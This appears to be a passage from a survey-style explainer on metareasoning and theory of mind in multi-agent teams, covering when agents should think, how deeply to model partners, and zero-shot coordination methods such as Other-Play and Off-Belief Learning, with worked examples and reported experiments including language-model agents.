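Now suppose robots A and B are moving a bed together and have to agree on one route. Either robot can run the timetable check, and each run subtracts 0.6 from the team's payoff. Sharing the result subtracts nothing, and a second run gives no new information. The table shows how much the team gains compared with taking the corridor without checking.

| | B checks | B doesn't check |
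|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| **A doesn't check** | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0 |

If each robot applies the single-agent rule, each finds that the check is worth 0.4 and runs it. The team then loses 0.2, which is worse than if neither had thought. Both robots calculated correctly, but A did not account for the possibility that B was already checking, in which case A's check was worth −0.6. Deciding who thinks is a coordination problem, like deciding who keeps to which wall.

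If the robots run identical software and haven't agreed beforehand who checks, their best strategy is to check at random. When each checks with probability $p$, the team's expected payoff is $0.8p - p^2$, which reaches its maximum of 0.16 at $p = 0.4$. With a fixed convention, such as "the robot with the lower serial number checks", the team gets the full 0.4. A message that settles who checks would therefore be worth up to 0.24 to the team.

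Zaroukian describes four ways to organise metareasoning in a team, taken from a 2020 survey by Langlois and colleagues. The four ways differ mainly in how much the agents communicate about their thinking.

| Design | How it works for the two robots | Where it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each robot decides alone whether to check; they exchange messages only about the task | Communication is expensive and coordination matters little | Both may check, or neither |
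| Communicating at the meta-level | The robots first agree who will check | Coordination matters more | Messages and delay before any checking starts |
| Separate metareasoning agents | Dedicated programs control the robots' reasoning | A partly centralised team | Extra programs, and messages to and from them |
| Single central metareasoner | One hospital server tells A to check and B to wait | Communication is plentiful | Every robot depends on its link to the server |

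The central design should give the best coordination where the network can support it. In the example, though, a serial-number convention does just as well without any messages, because the designers knew in advance that both robots would face the same check. They couldn't write such a simple rule if the robots' tasks changed from hour to hour and either one might be better placed to think.

### When should a team stop?

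A team also has to decide when to stop, and its members often can't see how much progress the others have made. *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2011) studies agents that each work on one part of a larger problem. Each agent runs an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment and still give a usable answer. The value of the combined solution depends on the quality of all the parts and the time taken.

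In the example, two agents each have a partial solution of quality 1, 2 or 3, and all nine combinations are equally likely. Each agent knows the quality of its own solution but not of the other's. Each number is what the team would gain from one more step of computation.

| | Agent 1 at quality 1 | Agent 1 at quality 2 | Agent 1 at quality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 at quality 1** | −2 | 0 | −1 |
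| **Agent 2 at quality 2** | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| **Agent 2 at quality 3** | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Agent 1 adds up each column, and only the first has a positive total, so it would continue only at quality 1. Agent 2 adds up the rows and would continue only at quality 2. If the team continues whenever either agent would, it continues in five of the nine cells, and the values in those cells add up to −3. Carlin and Zilberstein point out that the agents would do better to always stop.

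They would do better still if only one of them followed its own rule and the other always went along, because the first column adds up to 1. Both agents are after the same cell, worth 5, which the team can collect only once, but each agent adds the losses from the rest of its own row or column. As in the bed problem, the team gains a little if one agent acts on its own calculation and loses if both do.

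The result depends on how the team combines its members' decisions. In Carlin and Zilberstein's formal model, the whole team stops if any agent decides to stop. Under that rule, the same two agents would continue only in the cell worth 5, which is the best they could do.

The formal model also lets agents pay to find out how things stand. At each step an agent can continue, stop, check the quality of its own solution, or call a global check that tells everyone the quality of every part. Finding the best joint policy is NP-complete even when agents can check their own progress for free. (For NP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time.)

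Carlin and Zilberstein tested the model on two simulated rovers that had to plan which rocks to sample. They first ran the planning program 10,000 times to learn how quickly its plans tend to improve. When each rover treated the other as part of the environment, both got a policy of planning for four more steps and stopping without checking. Under the jointly computed policy, one rover planned for three steps before checking its progress, and the other checked after one. Computing the joint policy took about 3 seconds when the rovers could check only their own progress, and 129 seconds when they could also call global checks. A designer can do this in advance for a problem that small, but two minutes is too long for the rovers to spend every time their situation changes.

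### Satellites that decide whether to replan

*Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (Zilberstein and Chien, 2026) applies these ideas to satellites that photograph the Earth. Customers and scientists add and withdraw requests during the day. The usual approach is for the satellites to reschedule after every change, but satellites have slow computers, messages between them can cost money, and a satellite that is busy planning may miss a photograph it had already scheduled.

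Each satellite therefore compares the number of requests that would go unfilled because planning blocks the only photograph scheduled for them with the number of extra requests that a better schedule could fill after the planning pause. It can't find the best new schedule without planning, so it assumes that a new schedule would fill every request in its neighbourhood. It also doesn't have access to its neighbours' schedules, so it assumes that each neighbour would lose as many requests to planning as it would itself. This is a fair guess because neighbouring satellites have similar orbits.

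Suppose a neighbourhood has eight satellites and 40 open requests, and the current schedule would still fill 34 of them after a pause for planning. A new schedule could add at most six. If planning would make one satellite miss one photograph, that satellite estimates that the whole neighbourhood would miss eight, so it keeps the old schedule. If ten new requests then arrive that the old schedule can't fill, a new schedule could add up to 16, so the satellite replans.

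Zilberstein and Chien simulated constellations of 200 and 108 satellites with requests to photograph 634 cities. When few requests changed, satellites that could decline to replan sent 20% to 70% fewer messages than satellites that always replanned, and filled almost as many requests. The reduction in messages shrank as changes became larger, because replanning was then nearly always worthwhile.

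When planning was slow, the metareasoning satellites also filled more requests, up to about 30% more, but this advantage disappeared as planning time fell to zero. Zilberstein and Chien tested planning times of up to four hours, which they consider impractical, so a real operator may see a smaller gain. The saving in messages is the more useful result because it appeared with a planning time of only five minutes.

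In this design, each satellite decides independently whether to replan. According to Zilberstein and Chien, deciding as a constellation would take extra messages and computation to reach agreement, but deciding independently means that some satellites replan while others don't, which many scheduling algorithms can't handle. Their algorithm can, because a satellite that receives nothing from a neighbour within a set time treats it as inactive and carries on. NASA plans to use the scheduling method in its FAME mission, a demonstration with more than 60 spacecraft that was due to begin in 2026.

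### Thinking as a move in a game

Satellites in one constellation share a goal, but when agents have different interests, what each chooses to think about becomes part of its strategy. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) analyses two delivery companies that could save mileage by pooling their vans and parcels. Until a deadline, each company can spend its computing time on its own routes, its rival's routes, or a joint plan. One company then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for sharing the value of the joint plan. If the other refuses, each uses the best routes it has found for itself.

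A company that knows it will receive the offer should work only on improving its own routes. Better routes raise the lowest offer it would accept, and no other computation would help it more.

The company that makes the offer has a harder choice. Suppose it knows how much each solution will be worth by the deadline. Its own routes will be worth 6, its rival's routes will be worth 5 to the rival, and a joint plan will be worth 13. It can offer the rival 5 and keep 8, so it should spend all its time on the joint plan. If the joint plan would be worth only 10, the company would keep 5, so it should work on its own routes instead. Splitting its time doesn't help, because it will use only one of the two solutions.

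In practice the company can't be sure how good the rival's routes are. It may then help to spend some time solving the rival's problem, as the rival does, to estimate the lowest offer the rival would take.

When neither company knows which of them will make the offer, sometimes no pair of fixed choices is stable. If one company always computes the same thing, the other's best response makes the first want to compute something else. In those cases, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random what to compute. In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm use the term "deliberation equilibrium" for equilibria in which the agents' strategies include what to compute.

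When results are uncertain, the model requires both companies to know the same statistics about how quickly the routing programs improve on each problem, and each to know that the other knows them. The time needed to find the equilibrium grows extremely fast with the number of computing steps before the deadline.

### Why perfect metareasoning is out of reach

Choosing computations perfectly can be too hard even for a single agent. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proved this for three kinds of choice.

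An agent with several problems to solve must decide how to divide its time among them. For example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing time, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, for a saving of 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, for a saving of 4. The plan changes completely because the program makes little progress on the third city until late. The general problem is NP-complete even if the company can predict perfectly how much each hour will save. It becomes easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the one before, but many programs have a set-up phase that saves nothing.

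An agent must also decide which options to examine. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, but has time to test only some of them first. Choosing the best first test is NP-hard (at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems), even when each site allows only a single simple test.

The last problem is how to find out what situation the agent is in. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that might be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and a wrong guess would destroy it. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because if it is, the gap must be a staircase. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and listening, even though that test alone can't identify the gap. The one-step rule fails here because the best first test depends on how many tests will follow. Problems of this kind are PSPACE-hard,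 which researchers believe is harder still.

Conitzer and Sandholm's hardness results mean that a designer can't program the theoretically best policy and expect it to run in time. But the results concern the worst cases, which an agent may seldom meet, and Conitzer and Sandholm did not intend them as an argument against metareasoning.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) proved a more hopeful-sounding result about agents that must keep choosing between planning and acting, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm on the way. Choosing perfectly is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, so the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the planning time.

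This is little help to the rover. To work out exactly when to stop planning, it may have to run its planner to the end to see how the plan develops, and by then it has done all the planning it was meant to avoid. It would also have to know in advance how the planner will behave at every step.

Metareasoning also takes time, so the rover has to divide its time between planning and deciding how long to plan. Choosing that division is itself a metareasoning problem that takes time to solve, so the same question comes up again one level higher. Lin and colleagues describe this as an infinite regress of problems, each taking more computation to solve than the last.

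### How approximations get round the regress

In practice, designers end the regress by putting a rule that takes little computation at the top. The rule doesn't have to be the best one, only quick enough that deliberating about whether to run it would gain nothing. Horvitz and Breese, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, addressed the related question of how much of its limited resources an agent should spend on metareasoning when this leaves less for carrying out a solution.

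The one-step formula is the most common of the rules that need little computation. Lin and colleagues used a planner that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the cost of reaching the goal, and estimated from these bounds how much one more round of planning would help. The agent repeats the estimate at every step, so it can resume planning if it stopped too early. This reduces the effect of the rule's main fault, stopping too early, but the agent can't undo an action it has already taken.

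The rule can work well even where its one-step assumption is false. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) showed that the assumption doesn't hold in general. Their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search program that used the same method to evaluate positions, and it did so while examining far fewer of them.

Another approach is to learn the rule before the agent goes into use. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that the benefit of computing normally lies between the benefit of a single computation and the benefit of perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. The program learns from practice how to weight these two quantities and how heavily to penalize computation.

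Callaway and colleagues tested the learned rule on a task in which an agent makes a yes-or-no prediction and can first gather up to 29 clues, each carrying a penalty. The rule scored at most 5.19% below the best possible policy, whatever the size of the penalty. Where gathering more than one clue was worthwhile, it beat the one-step rule by 20.3% on average. They could calculate the best policy because the task is tiny, with a single unknown quantity. Nobody can do that for a robot in a busy hospital or for a language model. Still, in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), language-model agents that explicitly decided what work was worth doing did better at the main budget settings on four benchmarks.

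Larson and Sandholm warn that such shortcuts are riskier among competitors. A lone agent loses a little if it thinks slightly too little, but a rival that knows which shortcut the agent uses can plan around it. For example, if the agent follows the one-step rule, a rival could try to release its information in pieces, each too small to seem worth examining.

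## How deeply should an agent reason about another agent's reasoning?

If Robot A plans for another half-second and finds nothing better, it still has its earlier plan and has lost only the half-second. Adding an order of theory of mind is riskier because it changes what A assumes about B. If B is of order 0 and A starts treating it as an agent of order 1, A's predictions get worse, however carefully A works them out. The extra order can then lead to a worse decision even if the computation takes no time.

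### Level-k reasoning

Economists have studied depth of reasoning since the 1990s, often with a guessing game called the "beauty contest". Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess without thinking, their average will be about 50, so a player who expects this should guess 33. A player who expects everyone to guess 33 should guess 22, and repeating this step forever leads to 0.

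People stop reasoning much earlier. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that the typical first guess in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments was about 37, which suggests one or two steps.

The level-k model treats these steps as types of player. A level-0 player doesn't reason about anyone, and the modeller has to specify what it does. A player at each higher level responds as well as it can to the level below, so level $k$ corresponds to order $k$ of theory of mind.

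In the cognitive-hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, a player can believe that the others are spread over all the lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks half of the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of about 42, and so guesses 28 rather than 22.

Estimates of how deeply people reason vary, but all are low. Camerer and colleagues found an average of 1.5 steps across a range of games, while a later analysis by Wright and Leyton-Brown put it closer to 0.5. In a money-request game by Arad and Rubinstein, 84% of people chose actions that fit levels 0 to 3, according to *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024). In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) classified many players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as level 1 or 2. They also found that players with more experience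 or greater cognitive ability tended to reason at higher levels.

A player who makes a shallow guess may still be able to think further. Someone may see that the logic leads to 0 and still guess 22 because they expect the others to stop early. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) summarises Alaoui and Penta's model of "endogenous depth of reasoning", which separates how far a player can think from how far the player expects an opponent to think. It is a model of metareasoning because it treats thinking further as a choice that weighs the effort against the benefit.

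### When two agents think alike

Mu and colleagues studied a game in which the result depends almost entirely on how well two agents' theory-of-mind orders match. The agents choose A or B at the same time, without communicating. Each scores 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. In the simplest version, they can look back only one round.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. An order-0 agent reacts to its partner's A by switching to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B, as an order-0 agent would. With only two options, each extra order reverses the choice, so agents two orders apart choose the same option.

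| Orders of the two agents | Next round | Round after that | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, 0 and 2, or 2 and 2 | B, B | A, A | None |
| 1 and 1 | A, A | A, A | None |
| 0 and 1, or 2 and 1 | B, A | B, A | 5 each in every round |

Mu and colleagues call two agents matched when their theory-of-mind orders differ by one. Two agents of the same order are mismatched, because each assumes that the other reasons one step less than it does.

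Mu and colleagues tested this game with agents that ran on Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B. Each pair played 30 runs of 15 rounds. The mismatched pairs always scored 0 and the matched pairs always scored 75, the maximum. Two agents choosing at random would have averaged 37.5, so the mismatched pairs would have done better without reasoning.

In a second version, the agents could see how often their partner had chosen each option. Matched pairs again scored 75. Mismatched pairs averaged between 0 and 22, because agents that kept alternating eventually saw nearly equal counts, and a random choice sometimes broke this pattern.

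The pattern also held in more complicated tasks. When two agents had to get past each other on a small grid within 30 steps, matched pairs needed six to eight steps on average, while most mismatched pairs ran out of time. In a kitchen adapted from the cooking game Overcooked, with a limit of 100 steps, matched pairs took 44 to 51 steps on average to deliver a soup, while mismatched pairs averaged 84 to 100.

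The perfect split between 0 and 75 follows from the definitions, as the table shows, so the matrix game mainly tests whether Llama carries out the procedure in its scaffold. The grid and the kitchen are better evidence because the agents had more ways to succeed or fail. But Mu and colleagues made the kitchen fully symmetrical, which makes it harder for the agents to settle who does what. In any of these tasks, a simple convention could replace a lot of reasoning. For example, if player 1 always takes A and player 2 always takes B, they score 75 without any theory of mind.

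### An agent that learns its partner's order

Mu and colleagues address this problem with an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order during play. The agent keeps three simulated partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and treats them as competing experts. Before each move, every expert predicts what the real partner will do. The agent picks one prediction and chooses the action that goes best with it. After seeing what the partner did, it records which experts were wrong.

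They tried two ways to pick an expert. Follow-the-Leader always picks the one with the fewest mistakes so far. Hedge picks at random, but favours experts with better records. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, and every mistake multiplies its weight by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If the partner is of order 1 and the other two experts are wrong every time, the chance that Hedge picks the right expert rises from 0.33 to 0.58 after one round, 0.79 after two and 0.91 after three.

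The table gives the average scores in the version with one round of memory.

| Partner | Follow-the-Leader | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75 | 73 |
| Order 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Order 2 | 75 | 73 |
| Another adaptive agent of the same kind | 0 | 68 |

Follow-the-Leader scores 70 because it loses a single round. With no record to go on, it seems to start by assuming its partner is order 0, which also works if the partner is order 2 because the two orders behave alike. With a partner of order 1, it fails once and then corrects itself.

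The correction does not help when both agents use Follow-the-Leader. Both start by assuming that the other is of order 0 and will switch, so both stay with A. Each then sees the other stay, concludes that it is of order 1, and switches to B. They keep revising their estimates of each other in step, so they never choose differently. Hedge avoids this because its random picks soon make the two agents behave differently. The two robots that had to decide who would check the lift timetable needed randomness for the same reason.

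Hedge is guaranteed not to make many more wrong predictions than the best single expert. With $N$ experts and $T$ rounds, the excess grows no faster than $\sqrt{T \log N}$, even if the partner keeps changing. Follow-the-Leader has a stronger guarantee, but it requires a stable partner, so it doesn't apply when both agents use Follow-the-Leader.

Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agent in the kitchen with a hand-written planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. It mostly classified both as order 0. These were tests of zero-shot coordination, or cooperation with partners that an agent hasn't trained with. Across a mix of partners, the adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps, against 49 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning and 56 to 65 for language-model agents of fixed order. Adapting clearly helped the language-model agents, but it gave them almost no advantage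 over ordinary reinforcement learning.

Matching had a much weaker effect in a game with three options, where agents score whenever they choose differently. With one round of memory, mismatched pairs averaged 41 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74. Random play would score 50, so the weakest matched pair did slightly worse than chance. Mu and colleagues also raised the model's temperature, which makes its answers more random, from 0.1 to 0.9, so we can't tell from this result how much of the difference came from the extra option.

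This evidence comes from pairs of agents running one language model from 2024, on tasks with few good solutions and no communication. It shows that giving both agents more theory of mind can make a team perform worse, but not how often this happens when the scaffold doesn't fix each agent's order of theory of mind. A current model that could review ten failed rounds might notice the loop and try something else.

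### Can behaviour reveal how deeply an agent reasons?

An adaptive agent can learn its partner's order only when partners of different orders would act differently. In one of Mu and colleagues' kitchen runs, the adaptive agent learned nothing for four steps because the two agents weren't in each other's way. At the fifth step, both headed for the pot. A partner of order 0 kept coming and collided with the adaptive agent, while a partner of order 1 waited.

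In some games, players who reason at different depths always make the same choices, so an observer can't tell them apart. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of two agents who each claim part of a pool of items. If a level-0 player claims some of the items, a level-1 player claims the rest. A level-2 player then claims what the level-1 player would leave, which is the same set the level-0 player claimed.

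Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed games in which each level of reasoning up to at least 9 has its own action. In one of them, each player requests an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 if the request is exactly 2 less than the opponent's. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's earlier moves. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models.

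| Game | Opponent's depth described | Only past moves shown |
|---|---|---|
| Money request | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining over a fixed sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet had the lowest accuracy in every game when the prompt described the opponent, because beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step short, although the steps it did take were correct. When the models had to work out the depth themselves, they were usually within one level of the right answer in the auction but far from it in the bargaining game. Good results in one game are therefore weak evidence that a model can judge a partner's depth in another.

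The models also overthought. Against level-0 opponents, they often stated the opponent's move correctly and then reasoned several steps past the right response.

Teo found a different failure in the older Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When people repeatedly play a game in which they contribute to a common pot, they gradually contribute less as they see what the others do, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that the models settle on one level at the start and don't revise it.

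### When deeper reasoning pays

In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) simulated a negotiation in which deeper reasoning helps more. Three players on a board of coloured tiles need chips of the right colours to reach their goals. Two rivals each offer a trade to the third player, the responder, who accepts the better offer if it improves her position.

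An agent of order 0 learns from earlier games how often the responder accepts each offer. An agent of order 1 also puts itself in its rival's place. In one of de Weerd and colleagues' examples, it expects the rival to make either an offer worth 55 points to the responder or one that she will refuse, with equal probability. If the agent also offers 55, it gains 75 when she accepts, but half the time it will tie with the rival, and it will lose half of those ties, so it expects to gain $0.75 \times 75 = 56.25$. If it offers 60, it is certain to beat the rival and gain 70, so it offers 60. An agent of order 2 expects its rival to reason this way and offer 60.

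The agents played 1,000 practice games before each test game, and de Weerd and colleagues averaged the results over 5,000 runs. When the board and goals never changed, an order-0 agent gained 14.8 points against an order-0 rival, and an order-1 agent gained 16.8. When every game had a new board and new goals, the order-0 agent gained nothing and the order-1 agent gained 22.0.

The second gap probably overstates what theory of mind adds. There are about $3 \times 10^{17}$ possible boards, and the order-0 agent treats each as a new problem. It starts by assuming that the responder will accept anything, so on an unfamiliar board it asks for all her chips and gets none. A neural network that could generalize even roughly from one board to another should do better than this agent without explicit theory of mind.

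De Weerd and colleagues' agents gained more from orders 2 and 3 when their rival also used theory of mind, but order 4 added nothing. Extra depth did no harm against a simple rival, because the agents track their confidence in each order and fall back to a lower one when it predicts better. Mu and colleagues' agents couldn't do this because their order was fixed. Being able to reason at order 3 is therefore useful or harmless if an agent can choose its depth, but having to reason at order 3 every time can be a serious handicap.

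Most of the benefit went to the responder. On the unchanging board, the responder gained 21.4 points when both rivals were of order 0 and 28.1 when both were of order 2, while each rival's gain fell from about 15 points to 14.4. A rival benefits from reasoning more deeply than the other, but when both try it, they bid against each other and end up slightly worse off.

In an earlier study by de Weerd and colleagues, two agents took turns making offers on the same board, and higher orders of theory of mind didn't raise their scores. The researchers attribute this to the agents having more chances to learn from each other's moves, so simple learning worked well. They expect higher orders to matter less in cooperation too, because partners who share a goal try to be predictable.

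### Paying for perspective

None of these simulations charged the agents for thinking. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, added a charge to a model of two people, one of whom describes an object so that the other can pick it from a grid. Each may be able to see objects that the other can't. A person gives the partner's view a weight $w$ between 0 (ignore it) and 1 (rely on it fully), and chooses $w$ to maximise

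$$U(w) = P(\text{success} \mid w) - \beta w$$

where $\beta$ is the price of the effort. If effort is free, the best weight is 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. Each person's best weight depends on how hard the other is likely to try. A listener who expects detailed descriptions can spend less effort working out what the speaker sees.

Hawkins and colleagues tested the idea on 83 pairs of people. When curtains hid part of the grid from the speaker but not the listener, speakers used 1.25 more words on average, in displays where one word would have distinguished the object from the others they could see. In a second experiment, some listeners heard scripted descriptions that were less informative than people would naturally give. These listeners made fewer errors as the game went on, as the model predicts if they learn to compensate for a partner who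 isn't trying. The experiments support the direction of the predictions but not the particular weights, which depend on the researchers' choice of $\beta$.

Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, propose a stopping rule for nested beliefs. The agent keeps adding levels until

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid W^{k}] - \mathbb{E}[C \mid W^{k-1}] < \kappa$$

where $W^k$ is a model of the other agent with $k$ levels of nesting, $C$ is the agent's confidence that it can explain the other's behaviour, and $\kappa$ is the price of another level. The agent also never goes deeper than its own capacity or its estimate of the other's. This is close to the one-step rule for the value of computation, but it has a weakness for an agent that must act. It rewards a better explanation even when the explanation wouldn't change what the agent does. If B will keep north either way, A gains nothing by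 working out why.

### Too shallow and too deep

An agent that reasons too shallowly is easy to deceive. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a repeated game in which a sender offers to split a sum of money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, neither gets anything. A cunning sender can pretend to make offers at random. A receiver who reasons too shallowly to detect the pretence concludes that rejecting offers won't lead to better ones, and so accepts poor offers. A receiver who reasons one step deeper than the sender recognises the trick.

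But the same deep receiver does badly with a sincere sender. It reads simple offers as part of a scheme, responds to the imagined deception, and loses money. Alon and colleagues compare this to someone who waves at a friend who doesn't see them, and concludes that the friend ignored them on purpose, or even came to that street to upset them. They suggest that some paranoia may come from too much theory of mind rather than too little. Their evidence is a simulation, and the loss depends on the receiver always assuming that its partner reasons one step less deeply than it does. De Weerd and colleagues' agents, which can fall back to a lower order, should be less vulnerable.

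Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, therefore divide theory of mind into two steps. An agent first decides whether and how deeply to think about another mind, then works out what that mind contains. They argue that tests of language models cover only the second step, because the questions reveal the depth required. When they asked GPT-4o what order of theory of mind each question in two such tests required, it was almost always right, but an agent in a corridor has no question to infer the depth from. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* similarly objects that the false-belief tasks used with people can't capture how a real partner's strategy keeps changing.

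More reasoning doesn't solve the first step by itself. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers to theory-of-mind questions. Limiting the length of the models' reasoning improved their scores, which suggests that the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

Sometimes no finite depth of reasoning about another agent is enough. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) asked 802 people to play a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office, and they face a heavy penalty if they go to different places. Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to the office, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives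 at 8:40 should also go to the office, because the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and reason in this way. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, so the only safe plan is never to go to the canteen.

The colleagues lack common knowledge that there is time for coffee, which would require that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create common knowledge, and in a hospital, one broadcast to both robots could replace any number of nested guesses. Without an announcement, most people in the experiment didn't follow the argument to its end and kept trying to meet in the canteen, even after paying penalties. A player who does follow the argument goes to the office while such a partner waits in the canteen, and both pay a penalty.

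## What does working with unfamiliar partners require?

A convention such as "keep right" lets two robots pass without reasoning about each other, as long as both follow it. Agents that train together develop conventions without anyone designing them. One manufacturer's robots might learn that a flashing light means "I'll wait", while another's learn that it means "I'm coming through". Each fleet runs smoothly on its own, but when a robot from the second fleet flashes at a robot from the first, both drive on and collide.

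The collision is a failure of zero-shot coordination, since the two robots had not trained together or agreed on signals beforehand. Researchers measure zero-shot coordination by comparing an agent's self-play score with its score in cross-play, where its partner is an independently trained agent. That partner usually comes from a second run of the same training program with a different random seed.

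### Why self-play produces private conventions

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) isolates the problem with a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses it 10. Alice can signal to Bob by switching a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the score, or she can remove the wall, which loses the team 5 points. She can also end the game, which earns the team 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns it 0.5.

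Self-play agents learn either "light on means cat" or "light on means dog". Both conventions earn 10 points, and the rules favour neither. Two strangers who each pick a convention at random will agree half the time and average 0 points, so they would do better to remove the wall for 5. If Alice believes Bob shares her convention with probability $p$, her expected score from signalling is $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$, which beats removing the wall only if $p$ is above 0.75.

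Hayler and colleagues found that language models often signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that neither convention was inherently better, then chose "on means cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on means dog" to be the natural reading. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of its games, but in only about 5% when told that its partner was a copy of itself. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not learn anything from the light.

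### What a hint means in Hanabi

Most research on private conventions uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has five colours with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team builds one stack per colour in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared hint tokens to identify every card of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game.

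Suppose that in Hanabi, Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is red, and the red stack needs a 3. Taken literally, the hint gives only the card's colour. But hints are scarce and Alice can see the card, so Bob may conclude that it is the red 3 and she wants him to play it. This works if Alice uses hints that way. If she meant "this card is valuable, so don't discard it", Bob will play the wrong card and the team will lose a life. Hayler and colleagues saw this happen between language models in a smaller version of the game. The player receiving a hint often assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, even though the player giving the hint did not use hints that way.

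In the master's thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) measured how far conventions diverge between training runs. Agents from 12 runs at a medium level of skill averaged 17.92 in self-play and 3.20 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other runs. At expert level, the self-play average rose to 22.96, but the cross-play average fell to 1.78.

### Other-Play

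Hengyuan Hu, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play in 2020. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Cat and Dog, swapping the two animals is a symmetry. During training, the program applies a randomly chosen relabelling $\phi$ to one of the agents, and the pair learns to maximise

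$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_A, \phi(\pi_B))\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\phi(\pi_B)$ is Bob's policy with the labels changed. "Light on means cat" now earns 10 when the labels stay as they are and −10 when they swap, which averages 0. Removing the wall earns 5 either way, so the agents learn to do that.

Other-Play randomly relabels Hanabi's five colours during training, which can be done in 120 ways. This discourages conventions that depend on a particular colour, such as "a red hint means discard your oldest card". It does not discourage "any colour hint means play your newest card", which works under any relabelling. In Mirakhor's comparison, Other-Play agents scored an average of 24.14 in self-play and 21.77 with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with SAD, an older method without this protection, averaged 23.97 in self-play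 and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

As Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, the main limitation is that the designer has to know the symmetries in advance. This is easy with coloured cards but much harder in a hospital.

### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning, from 2021, changes how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. At the first level, the agent assumes that all past moves were random, so it draws no conclusion from its partner's choice of move. It still uses whatever those moves revealed directly, such as the colour of a card.

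In Cat and Dog, suppose Bob sees the light on and assumes Alice acted at random. The light then has no connection with the animal, so guessing is worth 0 on average, and Bob declines to guess and takes 0.5. Alice can work this out, so she values using the light at 0.5, ending the game at 1 and removing the wall at 5. She therefore removes the wall, and this method doesn't require anyone to list the game's symmetries.

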